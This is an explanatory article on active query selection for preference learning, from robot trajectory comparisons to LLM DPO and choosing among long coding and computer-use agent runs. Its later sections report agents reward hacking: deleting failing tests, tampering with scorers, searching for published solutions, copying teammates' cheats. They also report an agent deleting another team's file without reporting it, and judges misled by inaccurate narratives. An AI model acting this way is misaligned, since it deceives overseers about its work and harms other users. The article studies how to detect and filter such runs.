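A question that produces a near-tie is wasted only if the two candidates would have been nearly tied whatever the rater wanted. If the rater happens to like two very different candidates equally, the question was still worth asking, because the trainer couldn't have known the answer in advance.

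A popular older rule, *volume removal*, gives both questions about speed the same score. For two options it maximises 1 − Σ P(a)², where P(a) is the average predicted probability of each answer, and both questions reach the maximum of 0.5. Bıyık and colleagues proved that showing the same trajectory twice also reaches it. They argue that the rule had worked in practice only because the search for a question usually got stuck at a solution below the maximum.

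The robot can use the same measure to decide when to stop asking. If each question has a penalty in the same units, the robot asks the one with the highest gain minus penalty, and stops when this difference is negative for every question. Suppose the penalty is 0.1 bits and the person keeps choosing the faster option. The gain from asking them to choose between 8 and 2 metres per second is 0.72 bits the first time, 0.16 the second and 0.01 the third, so the robot asks twice.

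Bıyık and colleagues tested the rule with 15 people in two simulations and 12 with a physical robot. Everyone answered 15 questions from each method in random order. They rated the information-gain questions as easier than the volume-removal questions, and in the simulations they preferred the behaviour the robot learned from the information-gain questions. These tests did not compare either method with random questions. The formula counts a question as easy whenever the Luce rule predicts a confident answer, however long or confusing the clips are.

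### Active Preference Learning for language models

*Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (Muldrew, Hayes and colleagues, 2024) applied query selection to DPO. In each round, a language model writes two responses to each of several thousand random prompts. The method then collects a choice for only the 128 pairs with the largest gap between the two responses' implied DPO rewards, |s(y₁) − s(y₂)|. A variant first narrows the prompts to those on which the model's responses have the highest entropy.

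A large gap means that the model predicts the answer confidently. Muldrew and colleagues choose these pairs because they reason that a model early in training is often confidently wrong, and that DPO makes its largest updates when this happens. With a gap of 3, an update has a weight of 0.95 if the model ranked the pair wrongly and 0.05 if it ranked it correctly. A pair with no gap always has a weight of 0.5. Large gaps therefore produce bigger updates on average only if more than half of the confident predictions are wrong. If the model's confidence is justified, the rule selects the pairs that change the model least.

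The researchers tested two models with about 800 million parameters. One continued film reviews in a positive tone, and the other summarised Reddit posts. GPT-4 made all the choices and judged the results, because human judgments would have been impractical for so many repeated runs. The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred the trained model's reviews to the original model's, and the trained model's summaries to human-written ones.

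| Task | Choices used | Random pairs | Pairs with the largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 256 | 76% | 82% |
| Film reviews | 768 | 88% | 90% |
| Summaries | 256 | 55% | 56% |
| Summaries | 512 | 56% | 60% |

The average gain over random pairs was one to six percentage points. The first 128 choices made no clear difference, as expected, because the untrained model's implied rewards contain no information about the judge's preferences.

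*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested the variant with the entropy filter on four newer models with up to 7 billion parameters, again with AI judges. The variant did not consistently improve win rates over random pairs, and each cycle of selection and training took about 20 times as long. The paper suggests that a well-trained model's responses may already be varied enough for it to learn most of what it needs from random pairs.

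Selection did help in one unstable case, when the researchers trained the small model Gemma-2B to be harmless. Random pairs made some runs collapse, and average accuracy on general benchmarks fell by 10 to 12 points with two of the judges. With selected pairs, average accuracy hardly changed.

### Sixteen responses sampled, two shown

A gap between implied rewards doesn't measure how much a model still has to learn about a pair. Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, estimated this directly. Their system, developed at Google DeepMind, trains a Gemma model with 9 billion parameters and a reward model of about the same size. It repeats four steps:

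1. The policy writes 16 responses to each of 64 prompts, drawing every token from the five most probable ones.
2. For each prompt, a program selects two of the 16 responses, and the rater picks one.
3. The 64 picks update the reward model.
4. The reward model's predictions update the policy, which then writes the responses for the next batch.

Sixteen responses form 120 possible pairs. To choose among them, the researchers gave the reward model 100 additional output networks, or *heads*, which add less than 5% to its parameters. Each head is the sum of a fixed random network and a network trained on the picks. The fixed networks keep the heads' predictions different for responses about which the picks provide little information. Every head predicts the chance that one response would beat the other, and the program shows the rater the pair whose 100 predictions have the highest variance.

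This variance behaves much like information gain. In the speed example, it is 0.0006 for the near-tie, 0.20 for the choice between 8 and 2 metres per second, and zero for the collision. Asghari and colleagues give the example of a prompt asking whether a remark about drinking water is positive or negative. The variance was lowest for the pair "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", which differ only in wording, and highest for "positive" and "Neutral", where a pick shows which answer the rater considers right.

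An earlier system, *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (2024), instead sampled responses according to their estimated probability of being the best. It also needed far fewer choices than passive collection, but it improved only the reward model and left the language model fixed.

### The positive nudge

To update the policy, the system takes a pair of responses and raises or lowers the probability of response y in proportion to

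p(y beats y′) − ½ + ε

where p is the reward model's prediction and ε is a small positive number that Asghari and colleagues call an *affirmative nudge*. Each pair enters twice, once in each order. If p is 0.6, the two responses receive signals of +0.1 and −0.1 without the nudge. With an invented ε of 0.02, they receive +0.12 and −0.08.

Without the nudge, the policy's performance rose and then collapsed. The researchers could avoid this by training the policy more slowly or by using a version from before the collapse, but both gave worse results. The nudge may help because lowering the probability of one response raises that of others, including bad ones that the policy has rarely produced. With ε, the upward pushes are slightly stronger than the downward ones. A separate penalty keeps the policy close to a moving average of its own recent versions.

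The policy also learns from many pairs that no rater judges. For each prompt in the batch, the system adds the pair of responses with the highest and lowest predicted rewards. It then samples 16 responses to each of 64 further prompts and uses predicted reward to choose two pairs per prompt. As a result, 64 picks lead to policy updates on up to 256 pairs.

This is probably one reason the reward model was important. The researchers also tried updating the policy directly from the picks, without a reward model, as DPO does. The best version of this improved somewhat on offline training but was not competitive with their online method.

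### A measured tenfold gain and a projected thousandfold one

Asghari and colleagues compared their system with offline training on the starting policy's responses. They measured how strongly the rater preferred each trained policy to the starting one on 1,000 new prompts. Their full system did as well with fewer than 20,000 picks as offline training did with 200,000.

Query selection accounts for only part of this gain, since the full system also updates the policy after every batch and uses the nudge. The best test of selection alone compares the full system with a version of the online method that showed the rater two random responses out of the 16. The full system did better than this version too, but the tenfold figure doesn't measure that difference.

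The researchers also project that a million picks would do the work of a billion offline ones, a gain of 1,000. They trained on at most about 200,000 picks, so this is an extrapolation. It comes from fitting the curve

win rate = 1 − 0.5 (n/a)^(−b)

to each method's results, where n is the number of picks and a and b are fitted constants. For the gain to grow from 10 at 20,000 picks to 1,000 at a million, b must be about 2.2 times as large for the full system as for offline training. If the true ratio were 1.8, the gain at a million picks would be about 230. A modest error in the fitted curves would therefore change the projection several times over, even if the curves have the right shape.

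### What a simulated rater leaves out

A reward model simulated the human rater for all of these picks. It was based on Gemini 1.5 Pro, a much larger model that Google had trained on real human feedback. The simulator computed a reward for each output in a pair, then picked one at random with probabilities given by the Bradley-Terry model. The same simulator produced the final win rates, so these measure how well the policy learned the simulator's preferences.

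The simulated picks were noisy but still convenient for training a reward model. The simulator used the same choice rule as the reward model, a single set of preferences, and the same standard from the first pair to the last. Ziegler and colleagues, by contrast, had found that real raters' standards shift as a policy improves.

The potential saving in labour is still large. At the four minutes per comparison estimated in the last section, 20,000 picks would take about 1,300 hours, and 200,000 would take about 13,000. But the system waits for picks after every 64 prompts. One person would need more than four hours for each batch, so a developer would need dozens of raters working at once to keep the wait short.

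Selected pairs may also take longer to judge. In another of Asghari and colleagues' examples, where the prompt is a question about a short article, the two responses total about 60 words in the lowest-variance pair and about 250 in the highest-variance pair. A real rater would have to read about four times as much, apart from the article. A rule that divided the information gain by the expected reading time, or subtracted a penalty as Bıyık and colleagues do, might choose differently.

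Occasional careless answers would slow learning, but selecting questions might still help. If the person in the speed example answers at random 30% of the time, the choice between 8 and 2 metres per second provides 0.31 bits of information instead of 0.72. The near-tie also loses about half of its value, so the better question is still far more informative. However, *ActiveDPO* (2025) predicts that selection methods will perform similarly on very noisy data.

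A more serious problem would arise if raters were least consistent on the pairs the program selects. According to Ghafouri and colleagues, non-attitudes are common in judgments about values. The reward model may also be uncertain about pairs that call for such judgments, because the picks it learned from contradict each other. In principle, an ensemble's variance falls once it learns that a question has no predictable answer, but learning this takes many picks.

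A developer could also select the rater along with the question, because a comparison provides more information when a reliable person answers it. Liu and colleagues describe methods that do this.

### Tests with people in 2026

The recent tests with people are small and come from robotics. *CRED* (Tung, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) generates the comparisons that people judge. It samples several plausible reward functions, computes the best robot path under each, and selects the pair of paths with the highest information gain. It also changes the simulated surroundings to make the paths differ more, for example by turning a paved street into grass.

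Twenty-five people answered six questions per task with each of three methods. The first alternative also used information gain, but chose from random paths in random surroundings. The second showed paths based on its current best estimate of the reward. The table gives medians. Accuracy is the correlation between the learned reward and the intended one, and a lower workload is better.

| Measure | *CRED* | Random paths | Best-guess paths |
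|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, carrying a cup over a table | 0.97 | 0.75 | 0.51 |
| Accuracy, delivery through streets | 0.78 | 0.57 | 0.38 |
| Ease of choosing, out of 7 | 6.0 | 4.5 | 5.0 |
| Mental workload | 1.83 | 2.67 | 2.33 |

Informative questions were thus also easier for people to answer, as Bıyık and colleagues had found. The difference in accuracy between *CRED* and random paths was not statistically significant on the table task. Participants were also told what to prefer, such as keeping the cup away from electronics, which made it possible to measure accuracy but removed much of the uncertainty people have about their own tastes.

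Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, studied whether it helps to tell people why the robot is asking. A robot had learned to carry coffee from demonstrations that neglected one aspect of the task, such as the distance to a nearby person. In one condition, the program discarded what it had inferred about that aspect, so that choosing questions by information gain led it to ask about the aspect. In another, participants read a note saying which aspect to pay attention to. Twelve people tried every combination, with ten questions per task.

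Both changes significantly improved the learned reward, and they worked best together. The note also made the questions easier and reduced the workload. But some participants disliked having to ignore everything else, and in simulations where only one aspect was uncertain, the benefit of such notes faded as the questions continued. Picks about a single aspect don't show how to balance it against the others. Merker and colleagues told the program which aspect the demonstrations had neglected, which a real robot would have to work out.

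Neither study had people answer randomly selected questions. Zhou and Biyik (2026) did compare active with random selection on human choices in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*. They tested five ways of estimating a reward model's uncertainty on 12 control tasks. With simulated raters and 60 questions per task, information gain was the only one of three selection rules that did at least as well as random selection with all five estimation methods, and its advantage was statistically clear with three of them.

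When Zhou and Biyik replaced the simulated answers with choices from crowd workers, none of the five active versions beat its random counterpart. They think this is because the workers differed in their preferences, which a model of a single rater can't represent. All the reward models predicted these choices poorly, with or without selection, so the result may be due more to the models than to the questions. Because the choices came from an existing dataset, the test couldn't measure whether selected questions tire people more or make them less consistent.

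## Choosing among long agent runs, 2025 and 2026

A person can review a picture, a short robot clip or a chatbot's answer within minutes. Since 2025, people have also had to choose among runs of *agents*, models that carry out a task by running commands, editing files or clicking on a screen. A single run may contain hours of software work or a hundred screen actions.

### What a rater can see of a run

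Reading several such runs in full is impractical. According to notes on a talk at a 2025 AI Engineer conference, Cursor's coding model Composer can use hundreds of thousands to millions of tokens and hundreds of tool calls in a single training attempt. At about three quarters of a word per token and 250 words a minute, a run of 400,000 tokens would take 20 hours to read. Some of those tokens may come from processing the same text again, but reading even a tenth of them would take two hours.

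Raters therefore look mainly at the result, such as the changed lines of code or the final screen, and don't see many of the steps that led to it. Some of those steps do harm that only appears later. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a test in which an agent had to free up space in a shared store of build files. The agent deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report, but a rater who checked only the free space would have approved the run.

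Choosing among runs is still worthwhile because they differ so much. Gonzalez-Pumariega, Tu and colleagues point out in *Scaling Agents for Computer Use* (2026) that small mistakes accumulate over dozens or hundreds of actions, so the same agent often succeeds on one attempt and fails badly on another.

### One pick spread over many actions

When a person chooses between two runs, the choice doesn't show which actions made one run better. Suppose two agents try to repair a program's login page, and their steps have the invented values below.

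| Step | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the faulty code | Finds it, +1 | Finds it, +1 |
| Handling a failing test | Deletes the test, −2 | Keeps the test, +1 |
| Repairing the fault | Repairs it fully, +4 | Repairs it but breaks the logout page, −1 |
| Total | 3 | 1 |

With β = 1, a rater picks run A 88% of the time, although A contains the worst step in the table. DPO then works with the probability of the whole run, whose logarithm is a sum over the agent's actions:

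log π(run) = Σ log π(action t | everything before it)

The update raises every term for run A and lowers every term for run B with equal weight, so the policy becomes more likely to delete failing tests and less likely to keep them. Winner-only training also reinforces the deletion but doesn't specifically discourage B's good step. If both runs open with identical actions, the terms for those actions cancel in DPO.

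More picks can correct the mistake, but the number needed grows with the length of the runs. Suppose deleting a test always lowers a run's total by 2 points, the values of all other steps vary independently with a standard deviation of 1, and the rater always picks the run with the higher total. The table shows the number of votes from the earlier formula, with z = 2, for pairs in which only one run deletes a test.

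| Other steps in each run | Chance that the run without the deletion wins | Pairs needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 84% | 5 |
| 50 | 58% | 155 |
| 200 | 54% | 626 |

Longer runs thus require more comparisons, and each comparison also takes longer.

One way around this is to compare runs that differ at a single point. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback without Reward Inference*, Zhang, Wei and Ying (2024) propose a method in which two runs start from the same situation, take different actions, and then follow the same policy. Any difference between the runs is due to the chosen action or to luck. The method finds the best action for the last step first, then works backwards.

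Luck can still mislead the rater. In a version of their example with numbers filled in, one action earns 10 points a tenth of the time and 0.9 points otherwise, while another always earns 1. The first averages 1.81 points but loses 90% of single comparisons. If the rater instead compares the averages of ten runs of each, the first wins 65% of the time. Zhang and colleagues suggest that people training drones could watch several flights by each policy before choosing. Their argument is theoretical, and with ten runs of each policy, a person would have to watch 20 flights for each choice. In *CRED*, the 2026 robot study in the last section, people chose between single paths, so its results don't show whether judging batches is practical.

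### Coding tools that run several agents

Several coding tools now let a user start more than one run and keep one result. In *PatchFusion and the Pass@k-to-Pass@1 Problem*, Vaughan (2026) explains that a user of OpenAI's Codex can request up to four attempts in the cloud, look at the code changes from each, and select one by hand. Vaughan also warns that attempts by the same model with the same settings tend to be similar, which leaves the user less to choose from.

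Cursor has a command that gives one task to several models. Each works in a separate copy of the project, and the user can bring the preferred changes into the main copy. According to the announcement *Cursor 3*, another agent comments on the results, and the user can ask it to merge parts of different ones. A merged result was never among the candidates, so it is a correction rather than a pick. In the forum thread *What’s the point of multiple agents?*, one person replied to Cursor's explanation of the feature, "I also don't see the value".

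Cognition, the company behind the coding editor Windsurf, introduced a blind version called Arena Mode in January 2026. Two agents with hidden model names work on the user's task side by side, and the user picks the better one (Cognition, *Wave 14*, 2026). Cognition charges the price of one run for both. The picks produce a personal and a global ranking of models.

Users made 40,000 picks in the first week, and those picks reflect speed as well as quality. Cognition's *Windsurf Arena Mode Leaderboard* explains that users may vote as soon as one agent finishes. For many tasks, perhaps most, either the first result was good enough for speed to decide the pick, or the slower answer wasn't much better. So some models ranked above slower versions of themselves that reason for longer. This ranking suits a company that wants to know which tool people prefer to work with. For training, though, a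 vote before the second agent finishes is a choice between a result and more waiting. Recording it as a preference between two finished programs would be the same error as assuming that a rater had read every candidate.

Cognition's *Arena Leaderboard* notes that in Arena Mode, the chosen response replaces the other and becomes the basis for the next turn. Conversations last three to six turns on average, so a user who picks at every turn judges several short stretches of work instead of one long one, which could reduce the credit problem.

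Public comparison sites evaluate agents in different ways. SWE-Agent-Arena runs two anonymous coding agents on the same task in identical isolated environments and ranks them by votes. Arena, best known for votes between chatbot answers, assigns each session in its Agent Mode to one randomly chosen model instead of using side-by-side votes. It then scores the model on the user's feedback and on what happened during the work. Using one model spares the user a second run, but doesn't show how another model would have done on the same task.

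None of these companies has clearly documented that it trains models on users' picks between runs. Cognition describes the votes only as a way to rank models. OpenAI's policy on individual users' content doesn't show what happens to the choice between Codex attempts. Cursor comes closest to documenting such training. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the company puts new versions of Composer into its product, observes how users respond, and turns the responses into rewards for training. A pick between runs would be one such response, but this general description doesn't establish that Cursor trains on those picks.

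### Turning runs into short narratives

If people can't read whole runs, a program could shorten them. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues did this for a model judge rather than a human rater. Their system, Behavior Judge, was tested on 361 tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday work on a desktop computer. It has three steps:

1. Agents make several independent attempts at the task, each starting from the same state.
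2. For every action, a model compares the screenshots before and after it and writes down what changed. For clicks and drags, the program marks the pointer's position and adds an enlarged view of the area around it. These facts form a *behaviour narrative*, together with the first and last screenshots of the run.
3. Another model reads all the narratives and picks one run in a single multiple-choice question.

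Picking one of ten runs by agents based on GPT-5 raised the task success rate to 69.9%, from 62.6% for a single run. A mix of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 reached 72.6%, about the same as the benchmark's human success rate.

The judge can only make a difference on tasks where some runs succeed and others fail. With GPT-5, there were 159 such tasks, and the judge picked a successful run on 78.4% of them. Picking at random would have succeeded on about 62%, an estimate derived from the totals. The picked runs succeeded on about 252 tasks, including 125 of the 159, so every run must have succeeded on the other 127 or so. An average run succeeded on 226 tasks, and subtracting those 127 leaves about 99 of the 159. By this measure, the judge achieved a little over two fifths of the possible improvement over random picking.

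The researchers then inspected the 35 picks that the benchmark's scripts had marked as wrong. The scripts accept only one predefined solution, and the researchers found only 12 real failures, which raised the judge's accuracy to 92.8%. They didn't inspect the picks that the scripts had marked as correct, so the check could only raise the figure. They also didn't measure how often a random pick would have satisfied a human inspector. The judge's true advantage over a random pick is therefore uncertain.

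How the runs were presented to the judge clearly affected the results. The next table shows results for ten runs by GPT-5 Mini, a weaker model that succeeded in 49.8% of single runs.

| What the judge received | Success rate of the picked run |
|---|---|
| A summary of three to six sentences per run | 55.0% |
| Screenshots only | 56.0% |
| A caption for each screenshot | 56.8% |
| Behaviour narratives | 60.2% |

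The short summaries did worst, presumably because they left out details that decided whether a run had succeeded. The screenshot version was also at a disadvantage because the judge could accept only about 50 images, or five per run. Comparing agent runs worked much better than scoring them, at least with these judges. In a separate test, a judge that scored each run from 1 to 5 without seeing the others reached only 50.4%, hardly better than a single run.

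More variety among the candidates didn't always help. With one run from each of four different models, at least one run succeeded on 80.5% of tasks, but the judge's pick succeeded on only 68.4%. With two runs each from GPT-5 and Opus 4.5, at least one succeeded on 79.1%, and the judge's pick succeeded on 71.6%. Adding weaker models made it slightly more likely that a good run was available, but it also added bad runs that the judge could pick by mistake.

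### Whether narratives would help a person

Narratives would save reading time. At 20 words per action, the narrative of a 100-action run would be 2,000 words long and take eight minutes to read. Reading four would take about half an hour, which is still much longer than the four minutes or so people need to compare two chatbot answers. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues tested the narratives only with model judges.

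Their failures suggest how a person could also go wrong. Eight of the 12 came from false statements in the narratives. In one task, the user wanted the colours in a photo to be more vibrant. The agent set the value to −17, but the narrative gave it as 17. Someone reading only the text would have had no reason to doubt it, although the final picture might have shown the mistake.

The other four failures came from agents that could both write code and use the mouse. One task was to hide the table rows that contained "N/A". In one run, the agent hid the rows with code, checked the result and stopped. In another, the agent didn't recognise that its code had worked and tried to hide the rows again with the mouse. The judge picked the second run, whose narrative described more activity and sounded reasonable. The researchers found that such runs produce richer narratives, and that the judge tends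 to choose those. A person comparing a description of 20 careful steps with a single line could easily make the same mistake.

Cursor's commenting agent carries a similar risk, because the user's pick may depend on how well an AI describes each result. It seems safer to link each statement in a narrative to the screenshots or commands behind it, so that the rater can check the few actions on which the runs differ. A developer could test this by giving some raters only the narratives and others the links as well, and comparing both groups' picks with those made after a full inspection of the runs.

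### When users see only one run

Most people who use an assistant see and judge only one result for each task. Tan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Learning from Single-Feedback Deployment Experience*, studied how a small model could learn from this kind of feedback. For each task, a simulated user gave the assistant a score and a comment on one run. Training on that run alone can teach the model that its work was poor without giving it a better example.

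Their method therefore saves a copy of the files before the user's task begins. After the user responds, the model makes seven more attempts in copies of those files, which the user never sees. A frozen copy of the original model writes a list of criteria, based on the task, the first run and the user's feedback, and scores the seven attempts against it. Each attempt k then receives an *advantage*:

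Aₖ = (rₖ − average score of the seven) / (their standard deviation)

(The actual formula adds a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.) Training makes the agent's actions more likely if they come from attempts with a positive advantage, and less likely otherwise. All the actions in an attempt share the same advantage, so this method also has the credit problem. But an alternative that used the same seven attempts and the user's feedback to give each token its own credit performed worse.

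To measure how much re-examining the candidates could improve results, the researchers took 100 research tasks with seven attempts each. On a scale from 0 to 100, a random attempt scored 29.93 on average and the best of the seven scored 60.06. The attempt the frozen model chose scored 50.19 when the criteria used the feedback on the first run, and 44.06 when they didn't. The table also shows the gain over a random attempt for smaller sets.

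| Attempts | Always picking the best | Model's pick, with user feedback | Model's pick, without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12.2 | 9.9 | 7.6 |
| 4 | 23.3 | 17.1 | 12.3 |
| 7 | 30.1 | 20.3 | 14.1 |

A perfect chooser could thus have doubled the quality of the result without any improvement in the model. Four attempts offer more than three quarters of the gain available from seven, which matters when a person has to inspect each one. The table also shows that a single comment from the user raised the gain from the model's choice among seven attempts from 14.1 to 20.3 points.

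A human chooser probably couldn't get the full 30 points. A larger model, which played the user and had a hidden marking scheme, gave the scores behind these figures. Its errors inflate the best score, because the highest of seven noisy scores is often partly luck. If all seven attempts were equally good and the scores had a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points, the best would still appear about 13.5 points above average. A real user might also care about things the marking scheme omits.

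Training on the extra attempts raised the model's average score on new research tasks from 21.3 to 41.2, compared with 37.0 for a method that learned only from the run the user rated. In a shorter test, the model still improved when 80% of the user's comments were deliberately misleading, partly because the frozen model could also use the task itself.

Tan and colleagues also found that the simulated user's score wasn't comparable with the frozen model's own scores, because the model gave higher scores. In 54 of the 100 tasks, the run that the user rated was clearly better than the average attempt, but in 29 of these, grouping the two kinds of score made it look worse than average. Training would then have discouraged good work that the user had rated fairly. The researchers therefore computed the advantages from the model's scores only.

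### Cheating runs that look like winners

An agent can also produce a good-looking result by cheating, for example by tampering with the program that scores it. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of the security company's own tests, reports how often agents from 20 models cheated in 25 scenarios. The average was 0.8% of runs for GPT-6.2 Astra, 8.0% for Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. Faisal reports that the highest figure was 62.8%, for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

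A larger set of candidate runs is more likely to include one that cheats. If cheating were equally likely in every scenario, a set of four runs would include at least one cheating run 3% of the time with GPT-6.2 Astra, 28% with Gemini 4 Neon and 98% with Gemini 3.8 Flash.

When some runs pass the tests by cheating, selecting runs by their results makes cheating more common among the selected runs than among all the sampled runs. Suppose an agent solves a hard task honestly in 10% of runs, cheats its way past the tests in another 10%, and fails in the rest. A developer who samples four runs and keeps one that passes will keep a cheating run about 30% of the time. With ten runs, this rises to 45%. Training on the kept runs would teach the agent to cheat.

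*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) examined 1,518 runs on 23 cybersecurity tasks. Without an instruction against cheating, models passed 41.5% of the time on average, but 37.1% of those passes involved cheating, such as searching the internet for published solutions, so the honest success rate was 26.1%. The strictest instructions reduced cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%, but some agents switched from searching the web to probing the test system.

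Seeing each other's work can also lead agents to cheat. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports experiments with 20,111 agents. Agents were told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, and 33% cheated in the first round, before any teammate had submitted anything. Of those that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated. Most agents copied the cheat even when it was labelled as rejected. Separate copies of a project, like those in Cursor, therefore stop one bad candidate from influencing the others, as well as keeping files apart.

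### Tests, model judges and people

Test suites are cheap to run and consistent, and they can check things that a person can't see in a diff. They also sometimes catch errors that a model judge misses. In Tan and colleagues' office tasks, agents learned to save plain text under a Word file name, and the simulated user still gave these files partial credit because the words were plausible. The reward collapsed after about 40 training steps. Training became stable once a simple program gave every invalid file a score of zero.

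But tests wrongly fail some runs and wrongly pass others. The OSWorld scripts had wrongly failed 23 of the 35 picks that the researchers inspected, while the cybersecurity tasks passed many runs in which the agent had cheated. The UK AI Security Institute's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations.

Model judges can read far more of a run than a person can, at low cost. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues paid about $0.72 for a run, $0.11 for writing narratives and $0.03 for a choice among ten runs. Half an hour of a rater's time at $14 an hour costs $7, about as much as generating the ten runs, and experienced programmers cost more. But model judges depend on accurate descriptions and favor runs that sound thorough.

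The best argument for human picks is that users know what they wanted, including things they didn't write down. A programmer may reject a patch that passes every test because it doesn't fit the rest of the project. Cognition claims that users are much more likely to judge the results well than any language model, but offers no measurements. Its 40,000 votes show that people are willing to choose during ordinary work, but not that they choose correctly. Participants in Wen and colleagues' experiment often misjudged programs even after checking them for several minutes. A fair test would have users, model judges and test suites pick from the same long runs, followed by a full inspection of every candidate.

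Efroni (2026) considers both people and models potentially unreliable at spotting cheating, so *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* plants known loopholes in tasks so that a program can detect when an agent uses one. Agents' logs are also useful. In five cases in the catalogue *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, agents took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review, but none effectively hid the evidence in its logs.

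A developer can combine these methods by using tests to remove invalid results and an automatic check of the logs to remove runs that broke a rule. The user then chooses among the few that remain, so they have less to read and are less likely to reward a run that cheated. For training, the developer should also record which runs the filters removed and which had finished when the user chose, because the user didn't reject runs they never saw.
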